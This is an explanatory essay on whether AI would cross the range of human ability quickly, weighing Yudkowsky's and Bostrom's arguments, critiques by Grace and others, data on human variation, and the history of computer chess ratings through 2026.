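# Whether human-level capability is a special point on the AI progress curve

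## What would make human level a special point?

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that matches people in general intelligence. It has common sense and can learn, reason and plan effectively across a wide range of problems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in roughly these terms and observes that people have expected such machines since the invention of the computer in the 1940s. Much of the argument since then has been about when they will arrive. People also disagree about whether AI will pass through the human level in days or in decades, and whether it will speed up or slow down on the way.

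Human level is a range because people differ a good deal in ability. The human range at a task runs from a weak or untrained person to the best human. An AI system is superhuman at the task when it outperforms the best human, and the crossing time is the number of years AI takes to get from the bottom of the range to the top. Some writers expect a very short crossing because they think the weakest and strongest human minds lie close together on the scale of possible minds. Critics reply that nothing about how AI is built singles out the human level, so the rate of progress need not change there, and that several past crossings took decades.

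### Yudkowsky's line of minds

The short-crossing argument owes much to a drawing in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, contrasted two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky's own scale runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee, the village idiot and then Einstein, with all four near the left, the last two almost touching, and the line continuing to the right. Yudkowsky justifies the small gap by anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he considers any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks". Both differ far more in design from a chimpanzee than from each other.

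Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit and objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed this to a cultural gap, since readers of science fiction about planet-sized computers reserve the right-hand end of the scale for those machines. That may explain why the two drew different lines, but it hardly answers the objection. Leaving room above Einstein makes the human range a small share of the whole line, but it does not settle how that range compares with the stretch below it, which a machine climbing from the bottom has to cover first.

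Readers of the blog Overcoming Bias, where the essay first ran, pressed the point harder than Hofstadter had. One of them, Anna Salamon, noted that the line could show either the design effort needed to build a mind or what the mind can accomplish. Measured by design effort, the gap between chimpanzee and human is clearly larger than the gap between village idiot and Einstein, since evolution took so much longer to produce it. Salamon thought this was less obvious for accomplishment. Yudkowsky agreed at the time that the two scales differ but doubted that they differ by much. A scale that counts how often a mind has invented general relativity can make the gap between village idiot and Einstein as large as one likes. Achievements also depend on circumstances, so if one Einstein were locked in an asylum while his clone was free to do physics, their achievements would differ even though their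 minds were identical. In 2025, Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein.

In Yudkowsky's other illustration, a virus kills enough high-IQ people to shift the whole IQ curve down by one standard deviation (SD). An SD is a unit of spread, and in a normal distribution about 68% of people lie within one SD of the average. Yudkowsky argued that the next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would have managed a McDonald's in the old world. This is a fair point about how societies fill their jobs, but it leaves open whether the new physicists would have found general relativity, which is the difference at issue on a scale of accomplishment.

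Bostrom adopted Yudkowsky's scale, as Brundage (2015) notes in the review *Taking superintelligence seriously*, and compared AI to a train travelling along it. The stop after human level is superhuman level, "just a short distance farther along the tracks". The train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station", and Bostrom thinks it more likely to rush through. Brundage points out that the book does not exclude a slow transition.

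The 2008 essay and its drawing are about distance in the space of brain designs, and they give no dates or rate of progress. Turning them into a forecast takes a further step, which other writers made explicit. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), read the diagram as a warning against timelines that put AI at mouse level in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, and so on in even steps. *The range of human intelligence*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, likewise treats the fast crossing as an extension of the original claim. The extended argument is that because human minds occupy a narrow band, crossing it would take little development work and so would happen quickly.

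Even if the drawing is right that the gap between an average man and Einstein is small, AI could take a long time to cross it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made this argument in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book. Davis called the smallness of the gap "true and important" but denied that it shows AI will get from average man to Einstein much faster than from mouse to man. The processes that made Einstein exceptional are rare, so researchers know less about them than about the processes all people share.

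### A narrow range, a bend or a ceiling

Bostrom presents three easily confused ideas on a single page. In his train metaphor, the short distance between stations implies that the human range is narrow, and the train's not slowing down implies that progress does not stall at human level. The third idea, that progress accelerates, comes from a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Human level could be special in any one of these respects without being special in the others.

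If the range of human ability is narrow, human level is special only in that AI passes through it quickly. This would happen even if the rate of progress did not change, because people's abilities would be close together on the scale used to measure AI.

A bend in the curve is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Good's argument predicts an upward bend, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a current version of it, in which software improvements could make progress faster and faster once AI can fully automate AI research and development, even with hardware held constant. Such a bend would fall somewhere near human level because human researchers now do the work that AI would take over. It would not necessarily fall at the level of the average person or the best one.

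A ceiling is a level above which a task, a test or a training method allows little further gain. If there were one at human level, AI progress would stall there. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an essay on the intelligence explosion, denies that human ability is "a natural plateau for intelligence" and attributes the human limit to accidents of biology, such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. Neither applies to a computer. The way developers train language models gives a different reason to suspect a ceiling. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text written mostly by people, and imitating people might bring little further gain once the model nears their level. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results and doesn't need a human example to copy, so it has no such obvious ceiling.

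### Width divided by rate

The relation between these ideas is simple enough to write down. Let W be the width of the human range on some scale, r the rate at which AI moves along that scale, in the same units per year, and T the crossing time. Then

T = W / r

Suppose AI ability rises at a constant 10 points a year on an invented scale. AI crosses the human range in half a year if the range is 5 points wide, and in 20 years if it is 200 points wide. In both cases, the graph of AI ability against time is the same straight line, so progress doesn't speed up or slow down anywhere in the human range.

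If AI starts 300 points below the weakest human, then with the narrow range, observers would watch it fall short of every human for thirty years and then overtake all of them within six months. This would look like a sudden acceleration, although the rate had never changed. Yudkowsky's argument, at least in its plain form, does not need progress to bend at human level, so the reply that "nothing bends at human level" does not by itself answer it. A critic has to show that the human range is wide compared with the yearly rate of progress.

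Bends and ceilings come in through r, as two further invented cases show.

| Width of the human range | Rate inside the range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 points a year | half a year |
| 200 points | 10 points a year | 20 years |
| 200 points | 40 points a year, after an upward bend | 5 years |
| 5 points | 1 point a year, close to a ceiling | 5 years |

The last two rows have the same crossing time for opposite reasons. So we cannot tell whether the range was wide or progress was slow just from the number of years AI took to cross the range at some task. We also need the rate of progress before and after the crossing. If the rate varies within the range, the crossing time T is the integral of dx / r(x) from the bottom of the range to the top, where x is the position on the scale and r(x) is the rate at that position.

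The discussion guide *Superintelligence 6* presents Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both stay constant across the human range, the time to cross it is W × recalcitrance / optimization power, where W is the width of the range, a separate quantity from the other two. An upward bend in the curve then means that effort has risen, perhaps because AI systems have joined the research, or that recalcitrance has dropped. Recalcitrance climbs steeply near a ceiling.

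The crossing time determines how long AI of ordinary human ability will exist before superhuman AI does. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* gives an example in which AI gains two points a year and takes fifty years to go from the average human to Einstein. That would give people time to work alongside such systems, test them repeatedly and build institutions around them, little of which they could do in a few weeks. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* contrasts human-level AI arriving as "a bolt from the blue" with its arriving in a world that has had nearly as capable AI for many years. If the crossing is fast, there would be no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error", according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

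### What to measure the width in

The formula gives a number of years only if width and rate are in the same units. Much of the disagreement about the human range comes from people measuring it in different units. In a 2017 essay, Alexander claims that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial "in any objective terms we choose", and lists evolutionary work, neuron counts, brain structure and performance on various tasks, but these measures do not all agree.

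Yudkowsky's drawing compares minds by brain design, and the human range does look narrow by that measure. But the measure is hard to use. One reader of the original essay pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts would put the mouse next to Einstein too. A more serious problem is that nobody has a figure for how much brain-design distance AI covers in a year. Test scores can't supply that rate, so dividing the anatomical width of the human range by yearly gains in test scores wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of how long AI will take to cross it.

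The human range can be very wide on tests. AI Impacts cites one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, when a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Those entrants were presumably already well above average. From this and similar cases, AI Impacts concludes that the human range is substantial relative to the range of ability below it. But test scores are an imperfect measure, because the gap between two people's scores depends on the questions chosen.

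Engineering effort, the work needed to build a machine of a given ability, is closer to what a forecaster wants. It is also what Davis had in mind. Two brains may be nearly identical, yet going from a machine like one to a machine like the other may still take years of research. AI Impacts is most interested in this measure but offers no formal unit for it.

One way to measure the gap between partial and full human-level capability is in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted upward for better algorithms. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson compares the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks with that needed for one that can readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson's best guess is that the first needs about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) more, which is ten thousand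 times as much, though anything from about 1 to about 8 OOMs is plausible. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the report on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also estimates the gap by comparing people. People of low intelligence can perhaps do about 20% of jobs, and judging by brain size and neuron number, less than 1 OOM of computing separates them from the most intelligent people. Alexander distrusts this comparison because AI could already write coherent, well-spelled essays, which some people cannot do.

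There may also be no single scale to measure along. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues against ranking all minds from less to more intelligent. If that is right, the width to be crossed and the rate of progress differ from task to task. Even on a single scale with a single unit, the estimates are far apart. If effective compute grew by one order of magnitude a year, a rate chosen for illustration, the crossing would take less than a year by the estimate from brain size and four years by Davidson's best guess.

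## Do similar brains mean a narrow human range?

Similar brains imply a fast crossing only if small differences in design also take little engineering. The AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, spelled out the whole argument in order to reject it. It has three steps:

1. The brains of the least and the most intelligent people are nearly identical in design.
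2. Getting from one design to a nearly identical one takes little engineering.
3. So once AI reaches the bottom of the human range, it will need little further work, and little time, to reach the top.

On this view AI would never spend years "employable but cognitively limited", as Grace puts it.

Human brains are largely alike in design, but they vary a good deal in size. Alexander's 2017 essay on Slate Star Codex cites a sample of 46 European-American men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. A chimpanzee's brain measures 275 to 500, so the smallest of the men's brains was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger. Alexander calls the two differences about equal. That overstates the human spread, but even among just 46 men it is more than half the gap to chimpanzees. Alexander himself says volume is only a weak measure of intelligence, because most harmful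 mutations would make a brain less efficient without shrinking it.

### Rocket cars and broken machines

Grace objects to the claim about engineering. The smartest people's brains could be "better instantiations of the same design" rather than better designs, just as one copy of a machine can have fewer faults than another.

She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. Their owner is also building a car, which is still slower than any in the yard. Because the rocket cars are so similar, the owner concludes that the home-made car will be racing along soon after it reaches two miles per hour. But a rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car, so a mechanic could fix it in an afternoon. The home-made car contains none of that work and might be two centuries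 away from the same speed. Similarly, a severely impaired person's brain contains almost everything that makes up a genius's brain, while an AI that performs as badly as that person may contain very little of it.

Evolution gives a reason to expect many faulty copies. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. AI Impacts points out that their number settles at the level where selection removes them as fast as they arise. To use made-up figures, suppose every child has one new mutation that slightly harms thinking, and selection removes 1% of such mutations per generation. The average person will then carry about 100 of them, because selection will remove one for each new one. By chance some people will carry 80 and others 120, so people will differ in ability. The calculation depends on the mutation rate and the strength of selection,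 which depends on how much harm each mutation does, but not on how hard it is to design a cleverer brain.

*Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, a forum essay that builds on Grace's argument, imagines 100 identical machines making widgets. Someone breaks a different part in each. Some machines stop, some slow down, some fail occasionally, and some are unaffected. Their output now varies enormously, although their designs are still almost the same. Breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it.

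AI Impacts applies this reasoning to an extreme case, brain-dead people, whose brains often have much the same architecture as anyone else's. If little engineering were needed to get from one design to a similar one, it should be easy to get from an AI at the level of a dead human to one at the level of a living human. Grace says that AI passed the dead-human level years ago, and that this was no sign that it was about to pass the living-human level. The example refutes the general rule that similar designs are close together in engineering effort, but it leaves open whether the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is small.

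AI Impacts applies the point to its own side too. Mutations would spread people out whether intelligence was easy or hard to improve, so the wide spread of human ability is poor evidence for a slow crossing, just as the similarity of brains is poor evidence for a fast one. The strength of the evidence depends on the prior probability that mutations alone would produce such a spread, which Grace thinks shouldn't be very low. She grants that the spread would be informative if the harm done by a single mutation closely tracked the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. Knowing more about why people differ would also help. For example, if people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, that would be some evidence that scaling up an AI brings large gains.

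Mutations may not be the whole explanation. Beren (2025), in *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically*, finds that general faults, such as inefficient neurons or poor connections, don't explain well why talent is so uneven within one person. Such faults should lower nearly every ability, yet some people are brilliant in many fields and bad at mathematics. This is stronger evidence against general damage than against damage to particular parts, the kind found in the widget machines. The economist David Friedman, in *Why isn't Everyone a Genius?*, offers an explanation for variation that doesn't require damage. He argues that the more smart people there are, the less each gains from being smart, because others already do the work that only smart people can do. In equilibrium, every level of intelligence that exists brings the same reproductive success. If Friedman is right, people would vary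 even if geniuses were no harder for evolution to build than anyone else, so we could infer little from the spread about how hard they are to build.

### How wide the range is

The spread in human ability should be measurable whatever its cause, but the best-known measurements seem to disagree. In some, the best people are ten or more times as good as the worst, and in others only two or three times.

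In 1957 the physicist William Shockley published a study of how much researchers in large laboratories produced. According to AI Impacts' summary, the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Zener's *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (1968) reproduces Shockley's data for Los Alamos, where 161 men published a total of 258 papers in four years and more than a third of the men published none.

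Paper counts are a doubtful measure of ability, though. Readers of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post about the study, suggested other causes for the skew: early success brings credit and money, which lead to more success, and people in good laboratories benefit from the help of now-forgotten colleagues. AI Impacts itself says it is unclear how much of such differences comes from general cognitive ability and how much from learned or non-cognitive skills.

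Putnam scores, which AI Impacts also cites, measure thinking more directly. The latest results are even more lopsided than the ones it used. The Mathematical Association of America's (MAA's) *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* gives a top score of 110 out of 120 in December 2025, an average of about 10 and a median of 2. The ranks in MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026) imply that about 1,700 of the 4,329 entrants, or 40%, scored zero, and that only 71 got half marks or better. The winner scored 55 times the median, but an easier exam would have separated the students at the bottom and bunched those at the top.

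The psychologist David Wechsler took the opposite view in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), concluding that people differ less than most of us believe. He gathered about ninety sets of measurements, each covering from about 200 to nearly 100,000 people, and divided the value for the 999th person in every thousand by the value for the 2nd. Stephenson (1936), in a review of the book, lists some of the ratios, including 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.30 for IQ and 2.50 for card sorting. The highest in the list is 3.81, for a test of learning.

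Stephenson admired the work but doubted that the result would hold for mental abilities in general. In an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 applicants a year, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. Examiners could raise the ratio further just by adding questions and time, because the strongest candidates would keep gaining marks and the weakest would not. Stephenson wrote that everything depends on "units of amount". The same problem affects some of Wechsler's small ratios. Two body temperatures with a ratio of 1.04 in Celsius have a ratio of only about 1.005 when measured from absolute zero.

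Wechsler's method also leaves out the people the argument is about. He dropped the first and last person in each thousand because extreme values are unreliable. This is sensible statistics, but the human range extends to the best person at a task, who may be one in many millions. His ratios cover the range from a very weak person to a very good one, which excludes people as exceptional as Einstein.

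Even so, both findings can be true, because Wechsler mostly measured simple abilities and Shockley measured the product of many. Shockley suggested that publishing a paper means clearing eight hurdles in a row:

- thinking of a good problem
- being able to work on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- knowing when to stop and write up
- writing adequately
- profiting from criticism
- submitting the paper
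- persisting with the changes that the journal wants

A researcher's output is then proportional to the product of their chances of clearing each hurdle. Someone 50% better than average at all eight would publish about 26 times as much as the average researcher (1.5⁸ ≈ 26).

Zener found that fewer factors were enough. He assumed that each factor is spread evenly between zero and a maximum, so its average is half the maximum. With three independent factors, the average output is ½ × ½ × ½, or one eighth, of the greatest possible output. For Los Alamos, this predicts that the top researcher would have about 13 papers, and the predicted curve fits the rest of the data closely. The fit doesn't show what the factors are. Zener proposed curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour, mainly because he had been recommending these to students for years.

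Unlike Wechsler's factors, Zener's go down to zero, but multiplying factors with narrow ranges can also produce a wide range of output. Suppose Shockley's eight factors are independent, each has a Wechsler ratio of 2.5, and the logarithm of each is normally distributed. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent quantities grows with the square root of their number. The ratio for output is therefore 2.5 raised to the power √8, or about 13, which is close to what Shockley found. If people ranked the same on every factor, the ratio would be 2.5⁸, or about 1,500.

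An AI can cross a wide range of achievement quickly if everything that goes into the achievement improves together. On these assumptions, an AI that improved by 20% a year in every factor would take five years to cross the range in any one of them. Its output would grow more than fourfold each year, so it would cross the thirteenfold range of output in under two years. If only one factor improved and the other seven did not, crossing the range of output would take about 14 years.

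### Practice and talent

These figures, including Wechsler's ratios, Putnam scores and paper counts, all mix talent with practice, so they don't separate what people could do from what they have learned to do. Wechsler's word "capacity" is misleading here. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer points out in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* that the capacity of a car boot is the amount of luggage it could hold, but Wechsler used the word for a person's ability at the time of the test, which is more like the number of suitcases in the boot.

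*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* argues that much of the dispute about the human range comes from this confusion. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen would easily beat almost anyone, but he has played for hours a day since he was five, and his lead over people who had practised as much would be much smaller. According to *Two explanations*, people with the same background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates, and those who can't learn calculus however hard they try have the equivalent of a broken part. The essay borrows an example from the educator Sal Khan. Four hundred years ago about 15% of people in Western Europe could read, and an educated person of the time might have guessed that at most 30% were capable of learning, but nearly everyone turned out to be capable of it. Stephenson similarly wrote in 1936 that most people with good intelligence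 and sound training could reach a high level in mathematics or medicine.

The claim about equal learning rates is plausible for many school subjects, but the essay supports it with examples rather than measurements. Shockley's researchers all had years of training and still differed at least tenfold. This doesn't refute the claim, because they had not all practised the same things for the same number of hours, but it suggests that training leaves much of the difference unexplained.

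The distinction between practice and talent matters for AI because developers can supply practice by running the same system for longer. If practice accounts for most of the distance between a novice and a champion, AI might cover that distance without any improvement in its design, even if it learns badly. By the essay's figures, the Go program AlphaGo reached the top of the human range with about two thousand times as much experience as a human champion, needing a hundred million games to match Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. The argument from similar brains was meant to apply to differences in talent, which are harder to make up through practice.

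### Why the range might be so wide

Alexander wrote his 2017 essay because the anatomical argument had convinced him but the history of AI seemed to contradict it. Chess programs, for example, had taken decades to get from mediocre to world-class play. The first explanation he considers is Grace's, which he calls mutational load. He usually likes explanations of this kind, but he thinks this one leaves too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average man still looks far greater than the gap between an average man and Einstein. His objection is fair if the mutation argument is meant to explain why AI took decades to cross the human range, but Grace needed it only to show that similar brains don't guarantee that AI will cross that range quickly.

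Alexander next suggests that evolution didn't build brains for tasks like chess. Most people can catch a ball, which takes a great deal of computation, but can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. A bad chess player may be using the brain in this roundabout way, while a master has found a way to use much more of the brain's power. If so, the worst players are nearly as bad as possible, and the human range covers almost the whole scale of chess ability.

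If this is right, the range should be narrow for abilities that evolution did build into us. Alexander tested the idea on driving, which depends on recognising objects and moving around them. In 2017 it seemed to him that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers, which suggested a wide range for driving too. But this was only an impression, and progress within the range could also be slow because the last improvements are hard to make. Wechsler's ratios, which increase with the complexity of the ability, fit the idea somewhat better.

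Alexander thought the best explanation was that humans are so far above other animals that even a small part of their lead is large by animal standards. He invented a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, mutations can leave a person far below Einstein but still well above a chimpanzee. An AI project that took five years to reach 20 points and continued at the same pace would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's score, and would spend more than 37 of them between the village idiot and Einstein.

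The men's brain volumes are Alexander's main evidence that this might be true. He also tried the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Alexander didn't know which comparison was right, and the quotient itself gives no reason to prefer either.

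Alexander saw a worrying side to this explanation. If AI progresses steadily, it would take decades to cross a wide human range, which would give people warning. But if evolution raised humans so far above chimpanzees in so short a time, then intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. The wide range would then also be a reason to expect the rate of progress to jump. In 2017 he saw no sign of this in AI, where improving a chess engine still took a lot of work, but he thought it might come after some critical mass.

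*Why so much variance in human intelligence*, a forum discussion, includes the argument that people owe much of their lead over animals to language, tools and training that earlier generations built up over a very long time. To the extent that this is true, evolution did not have to make the brain enormously better, and the human lead is weaker evidence that making a brain bigger keeps increasing its capability.

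### Small changes near the top

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, a LessWrong forum essay, defends the engineering step better than Yudkowsky's list of shared brain parts does. It starts from Einstein's achievements in 1905, when he proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity while working full-time in a patent office. His brain presumably differed from an ordinary physics professor's in a few settings, since it did not get three times as much training. The essay compares these settings to hyperparameters, the numbers that developers choose before they train an AI system. If small changes to such settings can turn a good physicist into Einstein, a small change to an AI near that level might produce a similar jump in ability, even without the AI improving itself.

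The argument is compatible with large differences in human achievement. On this view, Einstein achieved far more than his colleagues, and a small change in the brain was enough to produce the difference. Wechsler had said much the same in 1935. He thought that a genius hardly differs in capacity from a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to a vast one in output.

But Einstein's output may exaggerate the difference. A physicist who would have found special relativity a few years later gets little credit for it, so being slightly ahead of everyone can look like being far ahead. One reader of the essay made this objection and added that Einstein's lead over other people is almost no evidence of his absolute capability. Another thought such discoveries were easier to make in Einstein's day. The essay also relies on very few people, mainly Einstein and the mathematician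 John von Neumann.

Grace's rocket cars are a problem for this defence too. In a footnote, the essay's author concedes that the basic human brain may be at least as capable as Einstein's, and that evolution may have held most people back because very reflective people had fewer children. Einstein would then have had unusually few of these restraints. But removing a restraint is a small change only if the underlying design is already capable, and an AI that performs like an ordinary physicist might have no such hidden capability. Even on this account, the author finds it surprising that Einstein was so far ahead of others who must also have had few restraints.

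One commenter applied the same idea to AI. The commenter argued that abstract physics was of little use to our ancestors, so evolution never tuned human brains for it, and a lucky variation could bring a large gain. But developers deliberately tune AI systems for abstract reasoning, so the commenter predicted that most such gains should be gone by the time AI reaches Einstein's level. Another reader replied that someone could still discover a better tuning method, or tune a system for a task nobody had thought of, and that a fairly ordinary AI might then improve a great deal at once.

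## How long did AI take to go from beginner to champion at chess and other older tasks?

Chess programs took about half a century to go from the level of a human beginner to surpassing the best human player. Chess is the most useful of the older tasks for studying this progression because Elo ratings put the range of human skill and the yearly progress of programs on the same scale.

### How Elo ratings work

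An Elo rating is a score for game players in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of their games. Its inventor, Arpad Elo, treated a player's performance in each game as a normally distributed quantity, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), a history of computer chess. The usual formula today has a very similar curve. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score is

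E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

When a player rated 1700 meets one rated 1500, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.32, or 0.76. After the game, each player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the organisers choose. If K is 20, the stronger player gains about 5 points for a win, loses about 5 for a draw and loses about 15 for a defeat. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

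Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so a 200-point lead gives the same expected score, 0.76, among beginners as among grandmasters. A beginner rated around 800 is about ten such steps below Magnus Carlsen's 2882, the highest human rating on record. Adding 300 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so we can't compare ratings from two groups of players who never play each other.

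### The chess record to 2020

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program became the first to play complete games. That program was rated about 800, so chess programs seem to have spent almost no time below the human range. Forty years later, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match.

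AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 2006 rather than to that match, because winning a six-game match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. In 2006 the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. This was higher than Kasparov's 2851, the best human rating at the time, and Carlsen's later record. By July 2020 the top program on the list was rated 3558.

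Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year within the human range [(2902 − 800) / 49] and about 47 points a year above it [(3558 − 2902) / 14]. On these figures, the rate of progress barely changed at the human maximum.

The human range was also wide. AI Impacts cites typical ratings of 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. At 43 points a year, programs would need about 16 years to get from beginner to average, another 16 to reach professional level and 16 more to pass the best human. The human range makes up about three-quarters of the distance between Bernstein's program and the best one of 2020, a much larger share than on Yudkowsky's line, where the village idiot and Einstein are very close together.

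### How far to trust the straight line

The rating of 800 is the weakest part of the record. AI Impacts took it from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it, and found that other writers commonly rated the programs of the 1950s and 1960s between 800 and 1200. If Bernstein's program played at 1200, the average gain within the human range falls to 35 points a year, and progress above the human maximum was about a third faster. AI Impacts' summary also gives 11 years for the superhuman period, although its dates are 14 years apart. Dividing by 11 would give 60 points a year and wrongly suggest that progress sped up.

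The choice of 2006 matters more. The Swedish testers run programs on ordinary computers, while Deep Blue was a supercomputer with specialised chips. At the end of 1997, the best program on the Swedish list was rated only 2418. If Deep Blue was level with Kasparov's 2851 that year, then the best machine of any kind gained 51 points a year up to the human maximum and only 31 a year afterwards. Using only the Swedish list, which began in 1984 with the top program rated 1631, avoids both relying on Moravec's graph and mixing supercomputers with ordinary computers.

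| How the slope is measured | Points a year up to the human maximum | Points a year above it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' dates | 43 (1957–2006) | 47 (2006–2020) |
| The same, with the 1957 program at 1200 | 35 (1957–2006) | 47 (2006–2020) |
| Crossing in 1997, with Deep Blue | 51 (1957–1997) | 31 (1997–2020) |
| Swedish list only | 58 (1984–2006) | 48 (2006–2020) |

Depending on these choices, progress above the human maximum was between 0.6 and 1.3 times as fast as progress below it. The record is consistent with a modest slowdown or speedup at that point, but not with a speedup large enough to shorten decades of progress to months.

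The biggest jump on the Swedish list came soon after the crossing, in 2008, when the top rating went from 2935 to 3238. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts this as a four-year discontinuity, meaning about four years of normal progress at once, and finds no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The testers switched to faster computers just as a much stronger version of Rybka appeared, and both raised the rating. The top rating then hardly moved for five years and was 3241 at the end of 2013. The average gain over the six years from 2007 was 51 points a year, so the jump didn't start a period of faster progress.

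A more basic difficulty is that humans and programs now play in separate pools. The Swedish testers calibrated their list with games against people in 2000, but the last major match between a top human and a program was in 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik lost. Ratings above the human maximum therefore depend on games between programs. Pohl (2026), who runs long tests of chess programs, says realistic human ratings for them no longer exist, and calls his own ratings "Celo", for computer Elo.

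The lists' ratings for the same program can differ by hundreds of points. The leading program, Stockfish 18, is rated 4093 on one list in Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, and 3829 on another. Those two lists cover chess variants that shuffle the pieces' starting positions. But ratings for ordinary chess also differ: Pohl gives the program 3875, while Computer Chess Index (2026), another rating site, gives it at most 3665.

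One rough check against humans suggests that the Swedish list was still close to the human scale, though it relies on an estimate by Stockfish's own developers. When they released Stockfish 11 in January 2020, they estimated that it could play level with the human champion on a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings of thinking time. If each doubling is worth 60 to 70 points, Stockfish would be 600 to 700 points ahead with equal time. The gap between the top Swedish rating of 2019 and Carlsen's record was 647 points.

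### Since 2020

Progress in computer chess has slowed since 2020. When the Swedish list closed at the end of 2023, its top program was rated 3586, 13 points higher than the leader three years earlier. To measure progress up to 2026, we need a list that rates old and new programs together, because comparing the Swedish rating for 2020 with another list's rating for 2026 would mostly measure the difference between the lists.

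In Computer Chess Index's tests at its longest time limit, Stockfish gained about 51 points a year between February 2018 and September 2020 (133 in total) and about 25 a year from then to January 2026 (135 in total). Pohl's tests give a similar recent rate. Stockfish 16, from June 2023, is rated 3811 and Stockfish 19, from September 2026, is rated 3905, or about 29 points a year. The newest development version, which Pohl tested in late November 2026, is rated 3920.

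The most likely reason that the top programs' ratings are leveling off is the number of draws. In Pohl's tests, which start from openings chosen to make draws less common, 63% of Stockfish 19's 39,000 games were still drawn. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, a program that never makes a losing mistake can't fall far behind any opponent, so ratings have to level off as programs get close to making no such mistakes. AI Impacts knew of no upper bound on chess ability in 2020. If there is a ceiling, it is some 700 points or more above the best human, so it is unrelated to the human level.

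### Exponential computing behind a straight line

The steady rise in ratings depended on exponential growth in computing power. A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead and evaluating the positions that could follow. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give an example in which each player always has ten possible moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Each further move multiplies the computing needed by ten. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* puts the gain from each extra move of look-ahead at about 200 Elo points, so multiplying the computing by a given factor adds a fixed number of points to the rating.

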